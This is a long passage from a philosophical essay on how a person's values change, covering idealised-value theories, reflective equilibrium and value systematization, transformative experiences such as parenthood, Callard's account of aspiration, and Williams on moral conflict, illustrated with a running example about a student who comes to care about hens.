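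Suppose Clara's father would never care what happens to hens, however much he learned and clearly he thought. Railton could accept that Clara and her father have different interests. Smith would have to find a fault in one of them or conclude that neither has the kind of reason his theory describes.

### Whether correction is drift

The argument that correction is not drift has four steps:

1. What an agent truly values is what she would value under ideal conditions.
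2. Facts about her as she is now determine what that would be.
3. Learning changes what she actually wants, but not those facts.
4. So when learning brings her wants closer to the ideal, her true values are the same as before.

Railton's account supports the second step. Facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation give him an interest in clear fluids even while he is still asking for milk, and Lonnie-Plus would merely recognise that interest.

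But Lonnie's values don't change much in this case. He wants to feel better throughout, and he has chosen the wrong drink. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, lists eight people who seem to be mistaken about what to value, and finds that basically only one of them, Alfred, is making this sort of mistake. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple, unconscious robot made by mischievous aliens. The other cases are less straightforward. Denny, for example, knows that donating the price of a grand piano to a malaria charity could save several lives. He is inclined to buy the piano, but he would want to donate the money if he imagined those lives more vividly. Denny already has the relevant fact, so if reflection corrects him, it does so by changing how much he cares.

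The argument first stipulates that "values" means the fundamental preferences an agent actually has. If Clara gains one by thinking harder, her values have changed, because she didn't have that preference before. This is true even if she was bound to gain it sooner or later and is right to welcome it.

The third step is false in some cases, because an agent can drift from one fully informed set of values to another. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, describes Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school and acquire a banker's preferences. On a scale where 0 is the worst life and 1 the best, Paul rates life as a successful banker with those preferences at 0.3. If he became that banker, he might rate the same life at 1. Voorhoeve stipulates that Paul would give both ratings after ideal deliberation with full information, so neither is a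 mistake that further learning would correct. Railton allows for this, because he ties what is good for a person at a given time to the facts about her at that time.

The remaining claim is that some changes in a person's actual values bring them closer to a fixed ideal. These changes are drift in the neutral sense, and if the ideal exists, they are also corrections.

### Comparing every possible life

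Full information would include what each possible life is like for the person living it. The philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that anyone could know all this and still be a competent judge. In a review of Rosati's paper on full-information accounts of the good, Norlin (1995) explains her argument by contrasting the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream. Someone can try licorice and peach without acquiring different tastes. But a person choosing between a life of close attention to others' feelings and one of thorough insensitivity is also choosing which feelings to develop. To appreciate either life fully, she would already have to be the sort of person who lives it. A judge who could become both sorts of person would have so little character of her own that she would have no basis for preferring one life to the other.

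Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also concludes that the approach is unworkable. The LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs his reasoning. If the judge doesn't live the lives, she may miss what only experience can reveal. If she lives them in turn, her memories of earlier lives will affect how she experiences later ones. After a life as a concert pianist, for example, she can't find out what it is like never to have heard a piano. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she has to recover all her memories at the end and combine verdicts reached by different standards.

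The post's author replies that this argument assumes the judge must never make a mistake, which is more than anyone asks of other moral theories. Rough comparisons are often easy. One reader remarks that a day spent reading a good book is clearly better than one spent being beaten up by baboons. Another suggests that two lives may be incomparable if well-informed versions of the same person would disagree about which to recommend.

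Norlin similarly replies that Rosati's arguments apply only if the judge must know everything about the options, and that Rosati might accept an account that requires only as much information as the person can take in. This seems right as a defence of everyday correction, since Clara can find out that she was wrong to avoid lentils without sampling every possible human life. But what she can take in will grow as she studies, so an ideal that depends on it can change too.

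Rosati also argues that a person may not care about what her idealised self cares about. A tactless man's idealised self needs empathy to grasp how he hurts his friends. The man himself may lack empathy, and so may not care what his idealised self wants for him. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself would order the pie. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's motivations include his ideals about what kind of person to be, so the tactless man has reason to listen if he would like to be kinder.

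If he has no such ideal, the adviser's view hardly seems to correct anything he values. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds that an informed self can't reasonably want someone to have a desire unless that person could acquire it rationally. The advice is therefore limited by what the informed self could convey to him.

### How the facts are presented, and in what order

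Even a few facts can affect someone's desires differently depending on how she represents them to herself, as Velleman (1988) pointed out in *Brandt's Definition of Good*. Clara could learn how many hens die in a shed from a graph, a farm worker's diary or a film of one hen. All three could be accurate and vivid. If the film would make her give up chicken and the graph would not, the facts alone don't determine what she would want.

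Brandt could require Clara to consider the facts in every form and count only the desires that survive all of them, but she would have to go through the forms in some order. The form may also matter less than one would expect. In the replication of the Californian experiment, adding the film to reading and discussing Rachels's article made no detectable difference to students' opinions, though a single film shown once is a weak test of Velleman's point.

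Railton argues that people can often say how someone's desires would change if she learned one more thing, as with Lonnie and the milk. One could then build up to A+ through a long series of such small changes, provided that their order makes no difference in the end, which Railton admits is "a big 'if'".

In Strohmaier and Messerli's model, an experience changes a preference only if its intensity at least equals the person's commitment, so the order of experiences could affect which values a person ends up with. Suppose Clara has no settled view on whether animals or family traditions should come first, but once she adopts either view, her commitment to it is 6. One book argues for animals and another for traditions, each with an intensity of 5. If she reads the book on animals first, she puts animals first, and the other book can't change her mind. If she reads the same two books in the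 opposite order, she puts traditions first and keeps to that.

Railton has two replies. First, if several sets of wants appeal equally to A+, they may all be equally good for A, which makes A's good plural but no less real. Second, he notes that as people's beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to as well, so the desires of a being with a complete set of true beliefs might have little room to vary. This is weak evidence, because people also pick up beliefs from those whose way of life they already share. The first reply is better, but it means accepting that a person may have more than one ideal.

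### Many acceptable endpoints

Carlsmith considers the view that something is valuable relative to an agent because the agent would value it after being idealised. He asks how to tell which process of idealisation is right. On this view, there is no independent truth about value for the process to track, so one can't choose a process by its accuracy.

He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. If the altruist's idealised self has read the book, egoism is right for him, and if not, altruism is. As with McDowell's convert, the altruist's approval afterwards would not show whether the book had enlightened or brainwashed him.

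Full information makes the problem worse, because acquiring it would take an enormously enlarged mind. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light rather than happy puppies, for reasons he can't explain to the original Carlsmith. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become alien to him.

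An agent could choose a process for idealising her values by looking for one that is best whatever her attitudes. Full information is the obvious candidate, but it doesn't determine how to weigh competing values once she has all the facts. She could instead rely on her present attitudes towards ways of reflecting, but she may be torn about those too, and she would be using them to criticise everything else while leaving them uncriticised. If she relies on the attitudes she would have after idealisation, her reasoning is circular, because those attitudes depend on the process she chooses. Approval after the fact is also too easy to get, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could look back on the brainwashing and approve of it.

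David Enoch (2005), quoted by a reader under *Against utilitarianism*, asks why someone who believes that attitudes create value would idealise them. People replace a watch's flat battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows; if it did, the flat battery wouldn't be a fault. A reasonable answer is that a desire is for something in particular, and a misinformed person may want a thing that doesn't exist, as Alfred does. This gives a reason to correct factual errors, but much less reason to favour a calm adviser over an excited one, or a consistent adviser over one who is torn.

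In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) describes a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's, which is that people's responses don't converge. Carlsmith discusses the equivalent problem within one person, whose possible idealised selves may disagree, and his best reply is to tolerate some indeterminacy. Hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so that would be a mistake for him, even if those selves disagree about much else. A reader of his essay suggests idealising in small steps, with each stage approving the next. This would deal with the most obvious errors, though the reader expects hard questions to remain about which further steps are best.

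If nearly all of Clara's acceptable endpoints include concern for hens, she corrects a mistake when she begins to care about them. If only half of them do, the course has moved her towards some endpoints and away from others that were equally open to her. Carlsmith thinks a person in this position has to decide what to become, and that she can use facts about her hypothetical selves as guidance, but they don't determine her choice. Her decision may be good, but it changes her values without correcting them.

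### Reflective equilibrium and value systematization

People usually revise their values by comparing them with one another. John Rawls gave the name "reflective equilibrium" to the state in which someone's general principles and her judgements about particular cases support each other. To reach it, she starts with judgements she is confident about and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement clash, she revises whichever she finds less convincing, and continues until they fit.

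Carlsmith gives the example of Giovanni, who believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but acceptable to spend money on a suit when donating it could have saved a child far away. He also believes that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These beliefs are inconsistent, and Giovanni would give up the last one. He would then have to explain how the cases differ. Someone else might keep that belief and stop buying suits.

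Ngo, in *Value systematization*, describes a more specific process, in which an agent learns to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He is mainly interested in how an AI system's values might become coherent, but he begins with humans. Someone with many separate worries about damage to nature may come to see herself as an environmentalist. Ngo compares this to the way physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Scientists balance simplicity against fit with the data, but a person systematising her values balances it against keeping the values she has, which Ngo calls "conservatism". How far people take this varies with the person and the kind of value. Hardly anybody tries to systematise their taste in food, while utilitarians put simplicity first even when it leads to some conclusions that others find hard to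 accept.

Suppose Clara begins with five judgements about animals and considers two ways of organising them. In the simpler way, only suffering matters, and equal suffering always matters equally. The other adds a principle of loyalty to animals a person has lived with, even after they die.

| Clara's judgement | Suffering only | Suffering and loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to torment a dog for fun | Keeps | Keeps |
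| It is wrong to keep hens in cages where they suffer | Keeps | Keeps |
| She should rescue her own dog from a fire before a stranger's | Discards | Keeps |
| It would be wrong to eat her dog after it died peacefully | Discards | Keeps |
| It is fine to eat chicken from such cages on Sundays | Discards | Discards |

Either system removes the clash between her views on cages and on Sunday lunch. Either also settles cases she had never considered, such as shrimp, once she knows how much they can suffer. The simpler system uses only one principle, but it discards three of her five judgements. According to Ngo, many Westerners have moved partway toward the simpler system. They treat most of morality as a means of preventing harm, so they are less inclined than others to condemn harmless acts, such as eating a dead person who had consented to it.

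To choose between the systems, Clara needs to know how much she values simplicity. Suppose she scores each system by the number of judgements it keeps, minus a penalty w for each principle. Suffering alone scores 2 − w, and suffering with loyalty scores 4 − 2w. The simpler system scores higher if w is greater than 2, and lower if w is less than 2. Neither her five judgements nor the facts about animals determine w. Carlsmith raises the same difficulty for reflective equilibrium in general, since people have to decide how to weigh elegance against common sense. Using the weight that works in science, where simple theories are often true, makes sense only if values resemble the facts that scientists study.

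If Clara adopts the simpler system, she may still rescue her own dog first, reasoning that animals suffer less when owners look after their own. But she used to value loyalty for its own sake, and she now follows it only as a means of reducing suffering. Ngo similarly observes that systematising may preserve most of an agent's goals while changing which ones it pursues as ends and which as means. Clara's fundamental values have changed even if her behaviour has not, whether or not one regards the new system as an improvement. If she had instead found a principle that explained all her judgements without discarding any, she might only have put into words what she already valued.

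### Learning about one's own values

Putting one's values into words suggests that they already existed. In *We don't know our own values, but reward bridges the is-ought*, Wentworth and Lorell build on this idea, proposing that people hold beliefs about their own values and update them as they do other beliefs. People often say, for example, that they thought they wanted something until they tried it and found it "pretty meh", which sounds like a report of a mistaken belief. On this account, the evidence for updating comes from reward, roughly the brain's signals of liking and disliking.

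In one example, someone tastes escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys it and concludes that she values it. She then hears that it consists of ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers her estimate of how much she values it. When she hears that it is very healthy, she raises the estimate again without any new feeling, because she already believes that she values health. Finally, she reflects that any insect in her mouth would disgust her, so the disgust is weak evidence of what she values.

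The last step is what statisticians call explaining away. If the pavement is wet, it has probably rained, but rain becomes less likely once we learn that the sprinkler was on. Suppose the eater starts with a 30% probability that eating escamoles goes against her values and, independently, a 50% probability that she has an automatic aversion to insects. Either would produce disgust, and nothing else would. The probability of disgust is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. When she feels disgust, the probability that eating escamoles goes against her values rises to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 46%. When she becomes certain that she has the automatic aversion, it falls back to 30%.

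The calculation treats the automatic aversion as separate from her values, and one reader asked how she could know this. Another argued that nothing could settle such questions. If a man who loves singing finds it meaningless while he is ill, he may conclude that illness is distorting his feelings about singing, or that he values singing only when he is healthy. Both conclusions fit everything he feels. Similarly, some people would enter a machine that gave them perfect illusory experiences and others are horrified by the idea, and each group can accuse the other of misreading its own feelings.

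Wentworth and Lorell reply that they claim only that people *reason* as though they had real values to discover. They compare values to a computer-generated apple on a television. There is no apple behind the screen, but a viewer can still predict where its spots will be, and can sensibly blame the television rather than the apple if half the screen turns blue. They also accept that the apple might slowly turn into a different one, which would correspond to a real change in values. On questions that no evidence could settle, they compare a person's values to the temperature of a gas in a statistical model. Someone who knew the speed of every particle would still be slightly unsure of the temperature, but temperature is still a useful concept.

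The comparison with a gas helps Wentworth and Lorell's case only if the uncertainty is small. The remaining uncertainty about the gas is tiny, but people who disagree about the experience machine are far apart. Wentworth and Lorell would attribute this difference to the assumptions each person's brain brings to the evidence. They may be right, but then the evidence doesn't lead everyone with the same feelings to the same values, and those assumptions determine much of what each person values.

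A reader who had never eaten escamoles raised a more basic objection. If he tried them, he said, he would find out what they are like to eat, but it makes no sense to ask whether he had liked them all along. He compared a change of values to wine maturing in a barrel, which becomes something it wasn't before. Another reader answered that the first reader has no value for escamoles in particular before he tries them, but may respond to new things in a way that would lead him to like them under almost any normal circumstances. This is a fair description of what discovering a value could amount to, but it applies less well to someone who would have come to like the dish in one restaurant and loathe it in another, since nothing about him beforehand settled which.

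## Coming to care about something new

Clara's course taught her about farms through reading and discussion. Other kinds of understanding come only from living through something, and a person who gains them may value things differently afterwards. Someone who orders escamoles to find out whether she likes them risks only a bad meal. She risks much more to find out whether she would like being a mother, and by the time she knows, she may be judging motherhood by different standards.

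### Experiences that teach and experiences that change

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and she could only have learned this from an experience of that kind. An experience is personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences with very different ones. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) illustrates epistemic transformation with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is also epistemically transformative, but it is rarely personally transformative. Paul thinks having a first child is usually both.

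It is less clear how the two kinds of transformation are connected. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, writes that the new knowledge itself changes a person's preferences, values and goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* allows that the personal change may merely arise alongside the knowledge, in which case the new understanding would not be what changes the person's values.

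Parenthood could fit either description. Paul suggests the change may come from seeing and touching a newborn, but she also mentions hormonal changes in new mothers and fathers. If hormones lead a mother to put her baby's welfare above her own, her values have changed, but nothing she has learned justifies the change, as with the letter that ended a bereaved person's taste for company. Alternatively, she may always have wanted to love someone completely and have now discovered that parenthood offers this. Her new preference for being a parent would then derive from the older wish. Her concern for this particular child is harder to derive from anything earlier, because the child did not exist until recently.

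Epistemic transformation can also occur without any change of values. In *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* (2024), Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues propose a test for it. They trained a simulated agent to find its way around a flat world, then moved it to either a larger flat world or a three-dimensional one. They compared how long it took to adapt with how long an otherwise identical agent took after they had scrambled its earlier knowledge. They count learning as epistemically transformative if the old knowledge gives hardly any head start, and they report this result for the move to three dimensions. By "knowledge" they mean the agent's strategy for pursuing its goals, so an agent could have to relearn how to do everything while its goals stay the same.

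### Paul's argument about parenthood

Guides for prospective parents often advise people to imagine life with a child and ask whether it would make them happier. Paul argues that nobody can choose rationally in this way:

1. To choose rationally, a person must be able to give each important outcome at least an approximate value.
2. When people choose in the ordinary way, the outcome that matters most is what it would be like for them to have a child of their own.
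3. They can give this outcome a value only if they know what it would be like.
4. Having one's own child is unlike any other experience, so nobody can know beforehand what it is like.
5. A childless person therefore can't rationally give it a value.
6. So she can't rationally choose on this basis, whether she decides to have a child or to remain childless.

Decision theorists have rules for people who don't know how likely the outcomes are, but Paul argues that these don't help. One rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires knowing how bad each worst outcome would be. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite may expect it to be either delicious or disgusting, but in Paul's view she can't put a value on either possibility without knowing how intense the experience would be.

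The argument doesn't depend on any change in parents' values. It would apply equally to trying Vegemite, if that choice mattered as much. Personal transformation makes the choice more important. It also means the person may later rank the outcomes differently, which is a separate problem. For example, Paul asks whether a new parent will care less about her career, and whether she will still love her cat as much.

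Paul's conclusion applies only to people who decide by imagining what parenthood would be like. She allows that someone could choose rationally on another basis, and mentions that people used to have children because they needed an heir or more farm workers. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's “Transformative Experience”* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, repeats its author's 2013 view that people can decide rationally whether to try to have a child. This contradicts Paul only if it includes people who decide by imagining parenthood.

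### Testimony, statistics and higher-order preferences

Many critics deny that parenthood is so hard to know about in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling, or has watched a close friend become a parent, has at least some evidence of what it is like. Paul replies that if the earlier experiences Harman describes were similar enough to parenthood, the person was transformed by them. This reply keeps the definition intact but makes the argument depend on each person's history, since a woman who raised her younger brothers may be able to choose in the ordinary way.

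Other critics argue that a person can value an experience without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe the experience, and it would be rational to look. Paul answers that someone who looks for this reason is not basing the choice on what the experience will be like, and that in personal decisions the values should be the agent's own. The box is also an easy case, because any pleasure, however small, makes looking better than not looking. But a childless woman who gives her present life a value of 6 needs to know whether parenthood would be worth more or less than that to her.

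She might consult statistics instead. Paul cites an analysis of survey data in which no group of parents reported greater emotional well-being than people without children, though she calls the evidence mixed and controversial. Going by such averages, Sally should stay childless even though she has always expected a child to make her happy, and if the averages favored parents, Anne should have a child even though she has always expected one to make her miserable. Paul finds both choices bizarre, because Sally's and Anne's own feelings play no part in them.

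Sally could look for figures about people more like herself, but she may not know which group she belongs to. The philosopher Sarah Moss imagines a case in which half of all people find childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who hasn't decided about the epidural then doesn't know that her own chance is a half. Paul points out in a footnote that a person's preferences may change once she has a child, and she may come to value something she would have disliked before. Surveys of parents' satisfaction would then reflect their new preferences, and Sally would still have to decide whether those preferences should count in her decision now.

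One possible answer is to choose according to higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. A person might want to become someone who cares more about a child than about her career. Paul leaves this possibility open in a footnote, but her argument suggests that if the person's wish depends on what it would be like to have those preferences, she doesn't know enough to form it rationally.

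In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, Paul recommends that people choose instead by whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. They can know whether they want this without knowing what they will find. But this desire seems a poor reason to have a child, since it ignores the child's interests. It also doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, since each would reveal something new.

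### Counting the values of past and future selves

Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person count the values she will have as well as those she has now. In his 2019 account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, she first uses evidence about other people to estimate how each option would change her values. She then gives a weight to each of her past, present and future selves, averages the values they assign to each option, and chooses the option with the highest average.

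Suppose a woman was undecided at twenty about having children and would now rather not have any. She expects that she would be very glad to have a child if she had one, and that she would keep her present values if she didn't.

| Self | Weight | Value of having a child | Value of staying childless |
|---|---|---|---|
| At twenty | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| Now | 0.4 | 2 | 6 |
| In ten years, after the option in question | 0.5 | 9 | 6 |

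Having a child scores 0.1 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.7, and staying childless scores 0.4 + 2.4 + 3 = 5.8. She should therefore stay childless, though the margin is only 0.1. If she moves 0.1 of the total weight from her present self to her future self, having a child scores 6.4 and becomes the better choice.

A deeper difficulty is that the future parent's 9 has to be on the same scale as the present self's 6. Each self's preferences alone don't fix a common scale, because utilities can be rescaled. If the parent's 9 equals only a 6 on the woman's present scale, having a child scores 4.6 with the revised weights, and she should again stay childless. Pettigrew suggests a way to match the scales, but it is doubtful whether any such method works. Research on how disabled people judge their own welfare suggests that these comparisons are hard to make.

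The selves in the table disagree, but that alone is not conflict, just as it wasn't for the person who adopted a child. The woman is in conflict now only if she already cares about what her future self will want. Some people refuse to care about that. Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will destroy his ideals. He asks his wife to regard the loss of those ideals as the end of him. For him, the change would be unendorsed drift, and his future self's contentment is no reason to allow it. Paul similarly objects that Pettigrew's proposal treats a person's future selves as though they were other people.

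### Opting, converting and drifting

Paul and Pettigrew both discuss people who know that they are facing an important choice. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit also considered people who change without making one. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. She thinks that decision theory similarly suits ordinary decisions, and that decisions which transform the person making them need separate treatment. As she had already done in *Opting* (1985), she distinguishes three ways in which a life can change direction:

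- Opting: a person knowingly makes a decision that will change her core beliefs and desires and that she can't take back.
- Converting: a person changes abruptly, as Saul did on the road to Damascus, with little or no weighing of alternatives.
- Drifting: a person goes through a large change by small steps, without ever making a decision to change.

Suppose Clara never takes the course. She starts having lunch with some vegetarians because their table is by the window, and she gets into the habit of ordering what they order. One of them asks her to help at an animal sanctuary at weekends. Three years later, she finds she cares what happens to hens, although she never decided to.

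Ullmann-Margalit's "drifting" describes how a change comes about, so it differs from value drift, which can also result from opting or converting. A person can drift into a career, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, without any change in values.

*Expanding transformative experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences build up over long periods. Love is a good example. Neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor the dinner that follows transforms anyone, but someone looking back on decades with a partner may find that she could never have imagined the life she has or what she now cares about.

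According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ullmann-Margalit thought that people can make big decisions reasonably, even if they can't make them rationally, by making the change less abrupt and easier to reverse. For example, a couple might live together before they marry. This makes opting more like drifting, and she might have recognised the disadvantage that living together may change what each partner wants. The couple may then decide whether to marry using values that the trial gave them.

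### The student who wants to love music

Agnes Callard describes another way to gain a value, which she calls aspiration. An aspirant works to care about something she doesn't yet fully value or understand. Callard thinks many people become parents this way. As Thomason explains in a review of Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018), they fantasise about parenthood, try to learn about it and watch other people's children, so the decision to become a parent is one moment in a longer process.

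Callard's main example is a student taking a class in music appreciation. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls her Jane and contrasts her with Brad, who is taking the same class. Brad wants a good grade and doesn't mind if he gets it without learning to appreciate music. Jane wants a good grade too, but also wants to love music for its own sake. She doesn't love it yet and can't say to her own satisfaction what she expects to get out of the class. She uses tricks that a person who already loved music wouldn't need, promising herself chocolate if she listens a little longer and imagining herself walking into a concert hall as someone who enjoys what she hears.

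Callard doubts that the usual kinds of reason can explain why Jane listens. If Jane said she was listening because music is valuable in itself, she would be claiming a love of music she doesn't have. If she cited only her grade, she would be giving Brad's reason. If she gave both reasons, she would be describing someone who already loves music, and it would be strange for that person to take a class on how to appreciate it. Callard concludes that Jane acts on a single "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she doesn't yet have. It has a near side, which appeals to the person she is now, and a far side, which only the person she is becoming will fully understand.

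Aspiration differs from ambition, in which a person already understands the value of what she is pursuing. Someone who wants a million dollars and knows what she wants it for can pursue it without changing her values. Aspiration also has a definite direction. Callard doesn't count a young person who goes to Europe to "find herself" as an aspirant unless she is trying to find something more specific.

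A person also can't acquire a value merely by approving of it. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of the book, Callard (2018) imagines a feminist who realises that, given her other values, she ought to care about a form of activism that doesn't interest her. She has changed her mind about what she should value, but she still doesn't value the activism. She could cultivate an interest in it, as people join a gym hoping to come to enjoy exercise. In Callard's view, even then she would only be working out the implications of values she already had.

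Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson to show why it seems impossible to give oneself a new value. If Jane's new value follows from her old ones, it isn't really new. If it has no rational connection with them, then gaining it is something that happens to her, not something she does. Callard answers that the rational connection runs from the later self to the earlier one. Jane tries to live up to a later self who understands music, and that self's standards determine whether her present efforts succeed. This doesn't require the future to cause the past, because Jane's present desires and ideas can still cause her to change. Hartman, in a review of *Aspiration*, puts the solution more simply, saying that Jane can begin with a partial grasp of music's value and come to understand it fully through her own efforts.

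### Objections to aspiration

Katsafanas agrees that people try to acquire new values but doubts that they need a special kind of reason to do it. He used to hate running, although he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. He made himself run until it became easier, noticed new things to enjoy about it, and eventually loved running for its own sake. He thinks ordinary reasons were enough to explain why he ran at every stage, and that only their balance changed. He also points out that reasons often combine without simply adding up. An athlete wants to win and also wants an opponent who might beat her, yet nobody thinks this calls for a new theory of reasons.

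Katsafanas's objection is convincing about what explains each run or each hour of listening. But his own story ends with a new fundamental preference, since he came to love running itself as well as the things connected with it. Effort of this kind can change an agent's values, whether or not proleptic reasons exist.

Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, argues that Jane's reason isn't internal in Williams's sense, because one can't analyse learning to value something as satisfying the values one already has. A follower of Williams could reply that Jane already has a relevant desire, the desire to love music. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard answers that Jane's dissatisfaction with her own motives is an attempt to acquire a desire and "not just another desire". This is hard to accept, since someone who attempts a thing normally wants to succeed. But even if Jane already wants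 to love music, that doesn't make her later love of it a derived preference. Once she loves it, she will justify listening by talking about the music, and she could forget that she ever wished to love it.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, makes almost the opposite complaint, that her aspirants don't desire their pursuits and only respect them intellectually. This is a fair criticism of how Callard describes the music student, but many real aspirants probably enjoy a few songs before they can sit through a symphony.

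Callard also holds that people can aspire only to things that are really valuable, so nobody can aspire to be a gangster. Yet a young man might find a mentor in a gang, practise, and force himself to overcome his distaste for violence, much as Jane overcomes her boredom. His later self would probably approve. So Callard's account, like McDowell's account of conversion, needs some independent way to tell insight from corruption. But the young man's values change whether or not he counts as aspiring, and he may go through the same psychological process as Jane.

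### Conflict as a stage in gaining a value

While Jane is learning, she is divided between her old outlook and the one she is trying to acquire. In her old outlook, an hour of Brahms is mostly boring, and television would be better. In the new one, her boredom shows only that she can't yet hear what is good in the music. Callard calls this intrinsic conflict, because the two outlooks differ so much that Jane can't add up the reasons on both sides.

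Suppose Brahms scores 2 and television 5 on Jane's old outlook, and 9 and 4 on her new one. To combine these scores, Jane would have to decide how much weight each outlook deserves. Judging from the old outlook, she would give the new one little weight because it looks like a pretentious fantasy, and judging from the new outlook, she would give the old one little weight because it looks ignorant. More deliberation doesn't help unless she has a third standpoint from which to judge them both. On Callard's account, she settles the conflict by practising until she hears the music differently.

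Callard came to this idea through the problem of weakness of will. Someone on a diet decides that she had better not eat a cookie, then eats it because it is tasty. Callard argues that the dieter already counted its taste when she made her decision, so she can't count it again as a reason to eat. She must be acting from a point of view that her deliberation left out, in this case a childlike one that favours immediate pleasure. The argument depends on the claim that nobody can act on a reason she has already judged to be outweighed, and many people would say that they often do.

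The music class shows how conflict and drift can be part of the same process. In September, Jane doesn't care about music for its own sake. By November, she cares about it a little, but this new concern conflicts with her old habits, and she hasn't settled which ranks higher. By June, she loves music and goes to concerts without a struggle. Her fundamental values have drifted between September and June, and in November she is also in conflict. The conflict ends because her new outlook has largely replaced the old one. Hartman notes that merely endorsing a desire, by contrast, need not strengthen it, and so may leave the conflict unchanged.

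Payne (2026), in *Can Aspirants Love Themselves?*, uses this division to challenge the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of self-love. Frankfurt thought that to love oneself is, in part, to love wholeheartedly whatever one loves. Aspirants are divided, so on his view they can't love themselves in this way. Payne finds this hard to reconcile with the ordinary thought that trying to become better can be a form of self-love. If Payne is right, this kind of conflict need not be a defect in the person who has it.

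But people can gain values without intrinsic conflict. Katsafanas wanted to stop at every moment of his early runs, yet on his account he could weigh his dislike of running against its attractions in the ordinary way. A new parent may love her baby at first sight. Clara could eat with the vegetarians for three years and never feel torn, because each lunch was pleasant and didn't require her to do anything she minded. Intrinsic conflict also doesn't always lead to a lasting new value. Jane could stop listening to music in December and be happy with television by the spring.

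## Conflict among the values of one agent

Jane's conflict ended because her love of music displaced her old outlook, but Clara's could last for the rest of her life. If she cares about both hens and eating with her parents, she may face the same choice every Sunday without either value fading.

These values conflict as long as Clara has no settled ranking of them. She might also be undecided because she doesn't know whether she cares about hens at all or was only sickened by what she saw. That is uncertainty about her values, and learning more about herself could remove it. But she could be certain that she cares about both hens and family meals, and still not know which should take priority.

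Conflict also differs from being unable to compare options. By definition, conflict always leaves a gap in the agent's overall ranking, but gaps can have other causes. A comedy judge who cares only about how funny the acts are may still be unable to rank a pun against a pratfall. Such a gap isn't a tie. If the two acts were equally funny, adding a good joke to either would make it the funnier one, but often the judge still can't rank them.

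Many conflicts between values depend on circumstances. If Clara's parents started serving nut roast, her conflict would disappear without any change in her values.

Conflict within people is easy to mistake for disagreement between them. Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, imagines a town that forbids making music at home after midnight within fifty feet of a neighbour. A woman comes home late and sings to herself almost inaudibly. When researchers ask about cases like this, some people say the rule was broken and others say it wasn't. Knobe suggests that most of them feel drawn to both answers and then have to pick one. He calls the evidence for this indirect and inconclusive, and it concerns intuitions about old philosophical questions, not values. But the same may be true of the Californian students, who disagreed after the class about whether eating factory-farmed meat is unethical.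 They may have formed two camps, or many of them may have felt torn and picked an answer when the questionnaire required one.

### Williams on conflict and regret

Suppose Clara believes both that her aunt is coming by train and that her aunt is coming by car. When she notices the clash, she has a reason to doubt both beliefs, and once she is sure that her aunt is driving, she gives up the other belief without regret. But if Clara wants both to spend August in Greece and to finish a thesis, and she stays at home to write, she may still want to be in Greece and regret that she isn't.

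In a 1965 essay, since republished as *Ethical consistency* (2009), Bernard Williams argued that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. His best-known example is Agamemnon, who has to sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Even if Agamemnon decides for the best, this does not show that he had no obligation to her. He can reasonably feel terrible about what he did without thinking that he should have done something else.

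Williams had to answer a logical argument that one of the two obligations must be an illusion:

1. Agamemnon ought to save his daughter.
2. He ought to let the fleet sail.
3. If he ought to do each of two things, he ought to do both.
4. If he ought to do something, he can do it.
5. So he can do both, which is false.

Williams rejected the third step, which philosophers call agglomeration. Wants don't combine this way, since Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. If obligations don't either, two conflicting obligations can both be real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he argued elsewhere that rationality requires people to think conflicts of belief can ultimately be eliminated, and that the same isn't true of ethical conflicts.

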